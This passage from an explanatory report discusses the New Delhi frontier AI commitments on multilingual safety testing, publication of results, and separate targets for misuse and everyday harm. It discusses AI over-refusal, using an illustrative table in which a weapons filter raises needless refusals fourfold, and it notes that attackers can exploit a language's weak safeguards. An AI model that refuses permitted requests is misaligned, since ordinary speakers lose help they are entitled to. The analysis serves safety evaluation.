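The two commitments are to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, with flexibility to choose their tools and methods. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process,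 a voluntary scheme that began with the G7 countries.

This is a promise to test, not to reach a certain level of safety. A company that found a 10% unsafe response rate in Telugu and left the model unchanged would still have kept it.

The promise is also more about fairness than security. In the transcript published as Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw speaks of AI that works well across languages, especially in the global south, and does not mention misuse. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained that delegates had discussed national security risks urgently in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and called the existence of any commitments "a good sign", according to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New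 Delhi Declaration*. He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment but warn that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want independent testers and detailed results published regularly. Publishing results is a good remedy for everyday harms because speakers can see how well a model serves them, but it is riskier for severe misuse because a precise list of the weakest languages would also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's answer is to publish methods and overall results while keeping sensitive test items private.

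### Separate targets for misuse and everyday harm

The weakest-language argument doesn't apply to bad advice. A Bengali speaker who asks whether two medicines are safe together hasn't chosen Bengali for its weak safeguards, and a dangerous answer doesn't endanger anyone in London. How much that answer should count depends on which of the five rules the developer follows.

Self-harm is an intermediate case. A person in crisis who speaks two languages may try both, so the higher of the two rates matters, but that person is unlikely to try every language the model supports.

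A single score can hide the difference between two kinds of harm. Suppose a developer tests a model in the weak language with equal numbers of requests about weapons and requests that could produce dangerous medical advice, then adds a weapons filter.

| Weak language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers about weapons | 10% | 2% |
| Unsafe medical advice | 6% | 6% |
| Combined unsafe response rate | 8% | 4% |
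| Over-refusal | 3% | 12% |

The combined rate has halved, and the world may be safer. But speakers of the language get as much dangerous medical advice as before and four times as many needless refusals. With separate targets for misuse and for service to ordinary users, the developer would see that misuse had fallen and service had got worse.

The two targets also need different tests. For misuse, testers should start from what attackers might want, include every language in which the model can give usable help, and track the highest failure rate among those languages. For everyday harm, they should start from what people ask. Bhatia and colleagues note that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a health test translated from English may leave out questions that matter to Indian users.

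Training for the two targets separately may be hard. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one type of harmful request generally refuse the others, although the pattern was weaker on their second benchmark. If the same mechanism controls both targets, making a model more cautious about weapons could also make it refuse more medical questions. A filter outside the model that checks only for severe misuse could avoid some of these extra refusals, provided the developer tests how well it works in each language.
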